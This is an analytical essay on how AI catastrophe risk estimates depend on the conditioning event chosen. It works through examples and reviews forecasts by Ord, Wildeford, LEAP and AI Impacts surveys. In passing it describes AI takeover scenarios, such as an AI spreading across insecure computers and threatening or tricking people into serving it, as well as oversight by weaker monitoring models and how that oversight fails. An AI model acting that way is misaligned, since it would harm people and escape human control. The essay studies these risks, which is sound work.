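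Early arrival may also mean that AI improves faster once it arrives. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two reasons to expect this. First, AI could speed up its own progress by writing better software, designing better chips or expanding chip production, and the faster of these processes will probably be automated earlier. An early takeoff would therefore depend mostly on software, which can improve very quickly. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard and expensive, powerful AI will arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards, so early arrival is evidence that the improvements are easy.

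Faster progress leaves less time to react, and it may weaken some safety methods. Forethought points out that the most viable ways to prevent an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones. These methods work less well if the stronger models pull far ahead. If AI arrives later, safety researchers will also have had more years to work on the problem, and governments more experience with AI.

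The same note also gives a reason why early arrival could be safer. Today's AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which may make it relatively easy to train them to act on human values. A system that learned only by winning strategy games might be much harder to train this way. If AI arrives soon, developers will more likely have built it with today's methods. Forethought still thinks takeover risk is quite likely lower if AI arrives later.

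A shorter deadline could raise someone's estimate of the risk of AI takeover but lower their estimate for other catastrophes, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic. One of the two sets of estimates in Forethought's note puts the risk of a non-takeover catastrophe at 3% if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 4% for 2035 and 5% for 2045. These figures, which the note describes as guesses, assume that neither AI nor a tiny group of people takes control of the world. The estimates rise with later dates because the years before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous, and a later arrival means more of them.

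It also matters why AI is late. Under elifland's answer, a commenter who expected AGI soon explained why their risk estimates for late arrival were higher than they had expected. When they imagined AGI arriving in 2042, some of the worlds they thought of were strange, such as one where a frightening accident leads to a 15-year ban that ends when North Korea builds AGI. By then AI would be cheaper to make and might improve faster. The commenter thought that people who forecast slow, steady progress were describing a fairly safe world, but that a late arrival after someone held progress back could be quite dangerous.

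### Events defined by danger or impact

The definition of a conditioning event can also include part of the catastrophe. In July 2023, readers asked Peter Wildeford, then co-chief executive of the research organization Rethink Priorities and a paid forecaster, about AGI. He said he had trouble understanding what "AGI" specifically refers to, so he forecast "minimal menace" AI instead (Wildeford 2023, *AMA*). He credited the term to the AI researcher Caroline Jeanmaire and described it as AI with "the capability of autonomously causing existential risk".

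Wildeford gave a 5% chance that minimal menace AI would arrive before 2035, 20% before 2041, 50% before 2054 and 80% before 2400. These chances are unconditional, so they allow for wars, government policies that delay AI, and human extinction from some other cause. If minimal menace AI arrived by the end of 2070, he gave a 28% chance that an existential catastrophe attributable to it would follow within 100 years. He called his views tentative and said he didn't know how seriously to take forecasts more than 75 years ahead.

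The 28% is conditional on there being AI that could cause an existential catastrophe by itself, so it excludes futures without such AI. The condition still includes every catastrophe that an AI causes by itself before the deadline, because that AI must have had the capability. Narrowing the definition in this way raises the conditional probability, because it reduces the number of futures without reducing the number of catastrophes.

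In the three-world example, suppose that AI causes all 102 catastrophes by itself. If AI capable of causing a catastrophe arrives in 500 of the 1,000 futures, the conditional probability is 102/500, or 20.4%. If a stricter definition of "capable" leaves only 300 futures, it is 34%. If a system counts as capable only when it causes a catastrophe, it is 100%. The overall risk is 10.2% in all three cases.

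Wildeford's definition is far from that extreme, because he thought dangerous AI might exist for decades without causing a disaster. He gave a 73% chance that the world in 2100 would look broadly like the world of 2023, with no existential disaster and no explosive economic growth. Since he also gave a 50% chance of minimal menace AI before 2054, the probability of both must be at least 23% (50% + 73% − 100%).

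He forecasts a 10% chance that a rogue AI will have taken control of the world or killed everyone by 2100. Multiplying his conditional figure of 28% by his chance of minimal menace AI by 2070, which must lie between 50% and 80%, gives 14% to about 22%. This higher range is compatible with the 10% forecast because the conditional figure's 100 years can run until 2170, and many of the catastrophes could come after 2100.

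Events defined by impact can work in a similar way. If the event requires AI to transform the world, it excludes futures where AI falls short of expectations, which are often safe. It still includes futures where AI brings enormous benefits, so the probability of catastrophe needn't be close to 100%.

The Future Fund's definition counts any existential catastrophe caused by AI as AGI. Adding the same provision to the definition of full automation would more than double the forecaster's figure in the altered example, from 11.1% to 24.2%. In that example, 360 futures reach full automation and 40 of them end in catastrophe. The provision adds the other 62 catastrophes but no futures that end well, making 102 catastrophes in 422 futures.

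### Which way the figure moves

A stricter event has fewer futures, but it may also have fewer catastrophes. The figure rises if the catastrophes fall by a smaller proportion than the futures do, and otherwise it falls or stays the same. For nested events this can be written as

P(C|S) = P(C|L) × P(S|C and L) / P(S|L)

The numerator of the fraction is the chance of the stricter event given both the looser event and a catastrophe. The denominator is the chance of the stricter event given the looser event, whether or not there is a catastrophe. In the original example, full automation happens in 80% of AGI futures with a catastrophe and 50% of all AGI futures, so the forecaster's figure is multiplied by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and rises from 12.5% to 20%. In the altered example, the two shares are 40% and 45%, so the figure falls to 11.1%.

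A stricter conditioning event can raise or lower the probability of catastrophe, depending on whether the futures that meet only the looser event are safer or more dangerous than those that meet both. Which is true is a judgment about how AI will develop and when things will go wrong.

Effects can also cancel out. If 34 of the 80 catastrophes came before full automation, the forecaster's figure given full automation would be 12.6%, almost the same as her figure given AGI. The milder worlds would lower the AGI figure about as much as the early catastrophes lowered the full-automation figure, so someone who saw only the two figures could wrongly conclude that the choice of event made no difference.

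### Events that are not nested

Many pairs of events, such as LEAP's AGI and transformative AI, aren't nested. Knowing the probability of catastrophe given one event may then not help much in estimating it given the other.

Suppose the forecaster also considers transformative AI (TAI), which arrives in 500 of her 1,000 futures, and that AGI also arrives in 400 of those 500. These numbers and her 12.5% figure given AGI aren't enough to work out her figure given TAI. Anywhere from none to all of the 100 catastrophes with AGI could be in the 400 shared futures, and anywhere from none to all of the 100 futures with TAI but no AGI could end in catastrophe. The total is therefore between 0 and 200 catastrophes in 500 futures, so her figure given TAI could be anything from 0% to 40%.

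The range shrinks if the reader also knows her overall risk. Only 102 of her futures end in catastrophe, so at most 102 of the 500 TAI futures can, and the upper limit falls to 20.4%. For any event B, the overall risk sets these limits:

- P(C|B) can't be higher than P(C) / P(B), or than 100%.
- P(C|B) can't be lower than 1 − [1 − P(C)] / P(B), or than 0%.

The lower limit depends on how many futures have no catastrophe. If there are fewer of these than futures where B happens, some of the futures where B happens must end in catastrophe.

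These limits are narrow for likely events and wide for unlikely ones. If the overall risk is 10.2%, the risk conditional on an event with a 95% chance must lie between about 5.5% and 10.7%. For an event with a 5% chance, it could be anything from 0% to 100%. We can therefore infer very little from a forecaster's overall risk estimate about the risk they expect if an improbable kind of AI arrives.

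Getting an exact figure takes one more probability, the chance that B happens in a future that ends in catastrophe. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability, then gives

P(C|B) = P(B|C) × P(C) / P(B)

If TAI arrives in 60 of the forecaster's 102 catastrophes, P(B|C) is about 59%. Multiplying that by P(C), 10.2%, and dividing by P(B), 50%, gives a 12% chance of catastrophe given TAI. Counting directly gives the same result, since 60 of the 500 futures with TAI include a catastrophe.

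A reader who has a figure for event A but no overall risk can convert it directly, using the chance of each event and how often each occurs among the catastrophes:

P(C|B) = P(C|A) × [P(B|C) / P(A|C)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

AGI occurs in 100 of the 102 catastrophes and TAI in 60, so the first ratio is 60/100, or 0.6. The chance of AGI is 80% and the chance of TAI is 50%, so the second ratio is 80/50, or 1.6. Multiplying the 12.5% probability of catastrophe given AGI by both ratios gives 12% given TAI. The two probabilities are close only because the ratios nearly cancel. If TAI had occurred in 90 of the catastrophes instead of 60, the probability given TAI would be 18%, while the probability given AGI would still be 12.5%.

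## Worlds in which the event never happens

A figure such as "10% if AGI arrives by 2100" excludes futures in which AGI hasn't arrived by then. Some of these futures may resemble today's world with slightly better chatbots, but they also include ones where a disaster stopped AI research and ones where very capable AI falls just short of the definition of AGI. People often treat them all as free of risk, perhaps because they picture the first kind.

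Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2100. Of 1,000 futures, 300 have no AGI, and she sorts them by what happens instead:

| What happens instead of AGI | Futures | AI catastrophes | Catastrophes from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The science is too hard | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| A ban or lasting pause holds | 60 | 1 | 2 |
| Civilization collapses for another reason | 20 | 0 | 20 |
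| An AI catastrophe comes first | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Powerful AI just misses the definition | 110 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 300 | 15 | 40 |

Without AGI, her risk of an AI catastrophe is 15 in 300, or 5%, and her risk of a catastrophe from any cause is about 13%. These are averages over very different worlds. Every world in the collapse row and in the row where an AI catastrophe comes first has a catastrophe, because that is what prevented AGI.

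### What keeps the event from happening

The event might never happen because the science is too hard. Cappelen and colleagues mention two common reasons for expecting a technical plateau: larger language models may never learn to plan, and developers may run out of human writing to train them on. They reply that such obstacles matter more over the next few decades than over the few thousand years they consider. But if an estimate ends in 2100, a delay of a few decades may be enough to keep the event from happening in the period it covers.

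Even people who expect powerful AI soon may give some weight to worlds in which it never arrives. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord puts his median date for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science, at 2038. But his 80% interval runs from about three years to more than a hundred. If the interval leaves 10% on each side, he gives at least a 10% chance that such AI is more than a century away.

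A ban could also prevent the event, and the remaining risk depends on what the ban forbids. Cappelen and colleagues consider bans on AGI alone, on all machine learning, and even on programming languages. A ban on AGI alone would leave many capable systems in use. Ord warns that it might also leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race once the ban ends, although a long ban might become easier to maintain.

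A catastrophe might cause the ban. Cappelen and colleagues think AI accidents are one of the likelier ways a ban could come about, and suppose that if AI killed half of humanity, the survivors would surely agree to ban it permanently. If the population then recovered, humanity would have survived by their definition. Under a definition that counts the death of 10% of humanity as a catastrophe, the same future would count as one even though the conditioning event never happens.

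People might also refuse to build AI because it looks too dangerous. The most dangerous technology would then stay unbuilt, and the futures in which AGI does arrive would be safer as a result. Ord discussed this possibility in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* and doubted that it would help much, because the arguments about AI will probably stay uncertain. Some people will put the risk at 50% and others at 2%, and those who say 2% may go ahead on their own.

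A war or pandemic could stop AI research by destroying the industry it depends on. Whether that counts as a catastrophe depends on the outcome being forecast. A nuclear war, for example, could kill a large share of humanity and delay AGI past a deadline without being an existential catastrophe, since Ord saw no clear reason why a nuclear winter would bring down civilization in New Zealand.

AI could also do great harm before it qualifies as AGI. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk between 2025 and 2030. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The researchers' summary, *Prioritizing risks from AI*, explains that these estimates assume business as usual, whether or not AGI arrives.

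That study counts an outcome as "catastrophic" if it causes more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. This is a low threshold compared with the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. The study is therefore good evidence that experts expect serious harm from AI without AGI, but weak evidence about the largest catastrophes.

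LEAP's forecasts of smaller AI-driven disasters, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, support the same conclusion. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050 and, if one happens, a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. Someone with both views would put the chance by 2035 at about 31%, well above the implied chance of roughly 20% that most panelists will agree by 2039 that AGI exists.

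Finally, AI might become very powerful without meeting the definition. A system that beat top professionals at every office job but cost six times as much would not be AGI in LEAP's sense. Cappelen and colleagues also describe a danger that doesn't require superhuman AI, in which companies and governments put millions of human-level AIs in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems, and those AIs come into conflict with people. If each AI were only as good as an average professional, it would meet neither LEAP's definition of AGI nor the AI Impacts definition of high-level machine intelligence, so a disastrous conflict with them would fall in the no-event branch under both.

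This possibility matters more as AI improves, because a future without AGI could still have AI much more capable than today's. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes current systems as working with high autonomy and surpassing experts in certain domains, and projects that they will perform a broader range of professional tasks by 2030.

### Stricter events leave more risk behind

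Making the event stricter adds futures to the no-event branch and removes none, so the number of catastrophes in that branch cannot fall. In the three-world example, using full automation instead of AGI as the event raises the branch's risk from 1% to 3.7%, or to 9.7% if half of the full-automation catastrophes happen before full automation is reached.

The percentage can fall, however, if the added futures are safer than those already in the branch. The forecaster with 300 futures without AGI expects a catastrophe from some cause in 40 of them. If a stricter event added 300 futures with a 5% risk, the branch would have 55 catastrophes in 600 futures, and its risk would fall from 13% to about 9%. An estimate that assumes the stricter event would still omit the 15 catastrophes added to the branch.

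### When the product shortcut works

The product shortcut, which multiplies P(E) by P(C|E), leaves out the risk from worlds in which E never happens. In the three-world example, the overall risk is 10.2%, but the shortcut gives 10% if E is AGI, 8% if E is full automation, and 4% if E is full automation and half of its catastrophes come early.

If the catastrophe cannot happen without the event, worlds without the event add nothing to its probability. Someone estimating the probability that AGI takes over the world can therefore ignore worlds without AGI. The definition of the event can also guarantee this. For example, the Future Fund counts any existential catastrophe caused by AI as a case in which AGI was developed. Cappelen and colleagues define "extremely powerful" AI as AI with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. Under their definition, if AI progress plateaus before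 that point, neither a rogue AI nor terrorists using AI can destroy humanity.

Under these definitions, only estimates limited to catastrophes caused by AI can leave out worlds where the event never happens. An estimate that covers every cause still has to include the risk of war, pandemics and other disasters in those worlds.

Growiec and Prettner use the shortcut, although their definition of transformative AI (TAI) doesn't guarantee that it works. An AI that was excellent at biology and hacking but very bad at repairing roofs would not be TAI in their sense, but it might still be extremely dangerous. They acknowledge that their analysis leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, so the total risk is higher than their p(doom). Their formula works if p(doom) covers only doom through a TAI takeover.

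Leaving out worlds where the event never happens understates the total risk by at most the probability of those worlds. For someone who is 98% sure of AGI, the error is at most two percentage points. It can be much larger for someone who doubts that AGI will arrive. Suppose a skeptic gives AGI a 10% chance and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% with AGI and 2% without it. Multiplying the chance of AGI by the risk with AGI gives 2%, but the total risk is 3.8%, and nearly half of that comes from worlds without AGI.

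### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the risk by asking how humanity might survive. They describe four "survival stories", and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. In the first, a technical plateau prevents extremely powerful AI, and in the second, a ban does. In the third, which they call alignment, such AI is built but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity. In the fourth, which they call oversight, its goals do give it a reason, but people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems.

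They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. Each protection's chance of failure assumes that the earlier ones have failed, so the four chances can be multiplied even if the protections aren't independent. If each has a 50% chance of working when needed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

They illustrate the method with several imaginary people. Multiplying the two plateau failures together gives each person's chance of extremely powerful AI, and multiplying the other two failures gives the risk if it arrives:

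| Imaginary person | Chance of extremely powerful AI | Risk if it arrives | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 72% | 30% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 66.5% | 72% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |

The chance of a plateau cuts the moderate optimist's risk estimate from 25% to 6.25%. It lowers the pessimist's estimate much less, because the pessimist thinks plateaus are unlikely. The strong optimist gives each of the four protections a 90% chance of working and the pessimist gives each 10%, so the pessimist's risk estimate is 6,561 times the strong optimist's.

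Cappelen and colleagues don't treat all these people as equally reasonable. They reject the strong optimist's view because they see serious problems with every survival story. A plateau in AI progress would have to last despite the money and talent going into the field, and a ban would need countries and companies to stop racing each other. Alignment would have to hold even as humans and AI compete for resources and control. Oversight relies on fallible people and tools, and even small chances of failure add up over thousands of years.

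The long time frame makes these risks hard to compare with estimates for this century. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the risk would be about 7% by 2100 but 86% over 2,000 years. A plateau would also have to last far longer to count as a survival story than to delay AGI past 2100.

The paper also considers a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between a 5% and a 25% chance. It reports an overall risk of roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32%, because four stories that each have a 75% chance of failing give a risk of 0.75⁴.

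### Toby Ord's 1 in 10

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 10%. He told 80,000 Hours that he gave a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they did, an 80% chance that humanity would come through the transition in charge of its future. That leaves a 20% risk if such AI arrives, which becomes 10% when multiplied by the 50% chance that it does.

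He based the 50% on his own knowledge of AI, and it matched the typical answers he had seen from AI experts and the public. For the 20%, he pointed out that the people trying to align AI with human values were finding it extremely difficult and weren't very hopeful. The catastrophe he had in mind was a permanent loss of control over the future, and he did not claim that AI would kill everyone.

The shortcut is exact if the loss of control must come from something more intelligent than humanity. But Ord's account of how AI might gain power relies on abilities that humans already have. An AI could spread to millions of insecure computers, then pay, threaten or trick people into working for it, and build a criminal network as powerful as a country. If an AI could do this without surpassing humanity, there would also be some risk in the half of futures that the product leaves out. A 1% risk in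 those futures would raise his total from 10% to 10.5%.

The 50% and the 20% may also refer to different events, and multiplying them gives the right answer only if they refer to the same one. In *The Precipice*, Ord based the 50% on expert opinion about AI that could outperform humans at almost every task. In the interview, the 20% was conditional on the arrival of something more intelligent than humanity, which may be a higher bar. If that event had only a 40% chance and the risk given it was still 20%, the product would be 8% instead of 10%.

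Both corrections are small compared with the uncertainty Ord allowed in his estimates. He meant them to show the right order of magnitude, and told 80,000 Hours that someone who said 2% wouldn't be all that far from his view.

The no-event branch matters more for Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe from all causes. *Critical review of The Precipice* notes that unaligned AI accounts for about ten of those roughly 17 percentage points, leaving about seven for everything else. If those seven were split evenly between worlds with and without AI more intelligent than humanity, the shortcut would miss about three and a half points. It would miss more if other disasters often prevented such AI from arriving.

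Ord's 10% estimate also reflects his view in 2020. His 2026 timeline puts the chance of transformative AI within a century above 50%, and no higher than about 90% if his interval leaves a 10% chance on each side. Multiplying that range by his old conditional risk of 20% would give an overall risk between 10% and 18%. But this assumes that the conditional risk hasn't changed, and that AI capable of taking over the world is the same event as AI more intelligent than humanity.

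### Slow and rapid progress in LEAP

Wave 9 of LEAP, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, asked about catastrophe under two different conditions. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute set the threshold for catastrophe at the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe:

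| Progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the risk about twelve times as high by 2030, and five times as high by 2050 and by 2100. The scenario matters less for more ordinary harm. The median expert expected people to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 after slow progress and $70 billion after rapid progress, about 50% more.

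In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

The Institute also asked about catastrophes of this size from any cause. The median expert gave a 15% chance of one by 2100 if progress is rapid. In the median expert's answers, AI accounted for about 67% of the total risk with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that AI is becoming part of almost every route to catastrophe. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own.

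The Institute's summary doesn't give the any-cause figure for slow progress. Dividing the 2% AI risk by AI's 30% share suggests about 7%, so roughly five percentage points would come from other causes. Other causes also account for five points in the rapid scenario, the difference between the 15% any-cause risk and the 10% AI risk. If so, the experts expected rapid AI progress to add danger from AI without much changing the risk from other causes. The 7% figure is only a rough guess, because the median share need not equal the median AI risk divided by the median any-cause risk.

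The 2% risk after slow progress includes futures with AGI, because the scenario describes AI only in 2030 and AGI could still arrive in 2035 or 2060. Almost all of the 2% comes after 2030, when the condition no longer limits the speed of progress. For example, an expert might think that half of the slow futures eventually reach AGI and have a 3.5% risk, while the other half never do and have a 0.5% risk. She would answer 2%, although her estimate of the risk without AGI is a quarter of that.

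### Rebuilding an overall figure

Calculating an overall risk from LEAP's conditional figures also requires the probability of each scenario and the risk after moderate progress, the scenario between slow and rapid. The Wave 9 summary gives neither. In an earlier LEAP survey, from 2025, experts gave slow progress an average probability of 28% and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

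Suppose that these are probabilities and that the risk after moderate progress lies somewhere between the other two. The overall risk by 2100 is then

0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × (2% to 10%) + 0.23 × 10% = about 3.8% to 7.8%

The same calculation gives about 1.9% to 3.9% by 2050 and 0.3% to 0.7% by 2030. The ranges are wide because nearly half the weight is on the scenario without a published risk.

The weights are also out of date. The panel's experts have since come to expect a greater impact from AI, so they might now give more weight to rapid progress. If they put 10% on slow progress, 50% on moderate and 40% on rapid, for example, the range by 2100 would be 5.2% to 9.2%.

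A more basic problem is that the weights may not be probabilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) originally reported them as the probabilities that experts gave to the scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the question had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for AI progress.

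A predicted share of a vote is different from the chance of winning it. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. An expert who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose the "rapid" scenario gives it no chance of being the most popular choice. Another expert might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would predict an average share of 23%, but only the second would give "rapid" a 23% chance of winning.

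The Institute accepted the criticism, and its report now describes the 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. If the moderate risk is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is too, but the vote shares can't be used as weights to narrow that range to between 3.8% and 7.8%.

The same critic objected that even the slow scenario in the 2025 survey described AGI, or something close to it, by the end of 2030. Because panelists were choosing the best match, they could still pick "slow" for a world with much less progress than that scenario described. The slow share would then combine worlds with modest AI and worlds with very capable AI, which makes it even less suitable as the probability of a future without AGI.

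### Why the medians need not combine

Even with real probabilities for every scenario, combining the median answers might not give the median expert's overall risk. The law of total probability applies to each person's own answers, but the median for each question can come from a different person. Take three experts and just two scenarios:

| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if not rapid | Overall risk |
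|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 1% | 9.1% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 1% | 10.8% |
| C | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Median | 20% | 10% | 1% | 9.1% |

Putting the first three medians into the formula gives 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%. The median of the experts' overall risks is 9.1%, more than three times as high. Expert A is worried because rapid progress seems very likely, and Expert B because it seems very dangerous, but the medians for those two questions reflect neither concern.

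LEAP's experts disagree enough for this to be a real possibility. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. The Institute could avoid the problem by asking every panelist for the probability of each scenario and the risk in it, calculating each person's overall risk, and then taking the median. It already did this for AI's share of total risk, calculating each respondent's share before taking the median.

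## Surveys of AI researchers: every task or every job

AI Impacts has asked the same AI researchers how likely a catastrophe is if machines become able to do every task (HLMI), and how likely AI is to cause one at all. It has also asked when HLMI will arrive and when machines will be able to do every job (FAOL), which ought to be nearly the same date. A single consistent forecaster could not easily give the answers the researchers gave as a group.

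### Who answered, and how

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, including the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. It had working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would be no more likely than others to respond.

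*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* came out in a journal in October 2025, but its survey answers date from October 2023. In *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote that another wave had run in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon". The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but this policy preference can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

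Each person saw a random selection of the survey's questions, which yielded 1,714 usable answers about the date of HLMI and 774 about FAOL. About half of these respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half received three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and gave a probability for each.

The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points to show how the probability of arrival rises over time, then averaged the curves year by year. "50% by 2047" therefore means that the averaged curve reaches 50% in 2047, not that a typical respondent named that year.

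### Two dates for nearly the same event

The gap of more than sixty years between HLMI and FAOL was widest in the 2022 survey:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(For FAOL in 2016, the main text of *Thousands of AI Authors* has 2136 instead of 2138.)

The gap also runs in the wrong direction, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every job.

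Averaging did not create the gap. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw 2023 answers, and the medians are already far apart:

| Question | Median for HLMI | Median for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
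| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The median respondent gave FAOL a much smaller chance than HLMI even with ten more years for it to happen.

The forecasts also depend on the answer format. People who answered in years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, compared with 34 years for people who answered in probabilities. The gap between HLMI and FAOL appears in both formats.

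### Why the dates might differ

Grace and her colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is a framing effect: people answer differently depending on how a question describes the event. But respondents may also see tasks and jobs as less closely connected than Grace's team does, and the two sets of questions differed in other ways.

One difference is that only the HLMI question assumed no major disruption to science. Respondents asked about FAOL could allow for wars, collapses and bans, which would make their dates later. This could explain the whole gap only if respondents thought such disruption was very likely. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 54.6% chance within 40 years, assuming no disruption, and FAOL a 24.7% chance within 50 years, without that assumption. Someone who held both views and regarded the events as identical would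 have to give a major disruption at least a 55% chance, because the chance of no disruption multiplied by 54.6% could be no more than 24.7%.

The order of the questions also differed. Before estimating a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when four jobs would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also named a job they expected to be among the last automated and estimated a date for it. Thinking about that job first may have led them to give later dates for FAOL. The HLMI question did not prompt respondents to think of the hardest task. The most common category for the last job was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, so many of these AI researchers expected work much like their own to be among the last automated.

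Question order can't be the full explanation either, because the dates for single jobs conflict with the date for HLMI. Respondents expected automating surgeons and AI researchers to become feasible later than HLMI, although machines that do every task better than people could do both jobs. Asking about even one occupation seems to produce a later date than asking about tasks. People may associate a job, but not a task, with responsibility, trust and dealing with the unexpected.

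Some respondents may also have forecast adoption, although the survey asked only about feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, and respondents, who spent about 15 minutes on the survey, could have read it the same way. Allowing for delays by employers, regulators and customers could easily add decades to a forecast.

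The researchers also asked respondents how far their own research areas had come toward human-level performance, and extended the trend to get a third, rougher estimate of when AI will reach human level. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. This gives only limited support to the earlier date, because nobody knows how many research areas have to reach human level before machines can do everything.

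Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and gives them equal weight. He combines them using the median probability for each year instead of the mean, and gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He prefers a combined estimate partly because most people repeat only one of the two dates. Of the 20 works he checked that cited the 2023 survey, six gave only the date for HLMI, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither.

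A combined date can also hide how divided respondents are. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large group with probabilities near 0% and another near 100%. Few respondents had probabilities close to the average of about 45%.

### Catastrophe with and without the condition

Nearly every respondent also answered two questions about catastrophe. For one, they were asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five outcomes for its overall long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

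Each person then answered one of three questions that did not assume HLMI. The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another version asked about the same outcome if it results from human inability to control advanced AI, and another added a limit of 100 years. *Thousands of AI Authors* gives the medians, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) adds the means for all three:

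| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad impact, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Answers were no higher when the question assumed HLMI. The median was the same as for the general question, and the mean was seven percentage points lower.

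A consistent forecaster would seldom give a lower probability of catastrophe when assuming HLMI than without that assumption. The probability can be lower only if futures without HLMI are more dangerous, on average, than futures with it, and most people would consider futures without HLMI safer.

Suppose one person gave both means, 9% assuming HLMI and 16.2% overall, and meant the same catastrophe each time. The risk without HLMI would then depend on how likely this person thinks HLMI is:

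| Chance that HLMI ever exists | Risk of catastrophe without HLMI |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23% |
| 80% | 45% |
| 90% | 81% |
| Above about 92% | No consistent answer |

The averaged curve for HLMI passes 80% in about 2110 and keeps rising, so the lower rows are the relevant ones. They describe someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous if it can't do everything but fairly safe if it can.

The one defensible way to hold such a view is to expect the catastrophe to come first and prevent HLMI. A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of the survey argued that AI could kill everyone before anyone observes HLMI or FAOL. But a person who gives HLMI a 90% chance would have to expect an AI catastrophe in four out of five of the futures without HLMI. Some respondents may believe this, but it's unlikely to account for the average.

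### How the wording could lower the conditional figure

The questions more likely measured somewhat different things. The conditional question covered the impact of HLMI itself, while the general question covered all future AI advances. If terrorists used a weaker AI to design a devastating virus twenty years before HLMI arrived, the virus would count under the general question but not the conditional one.

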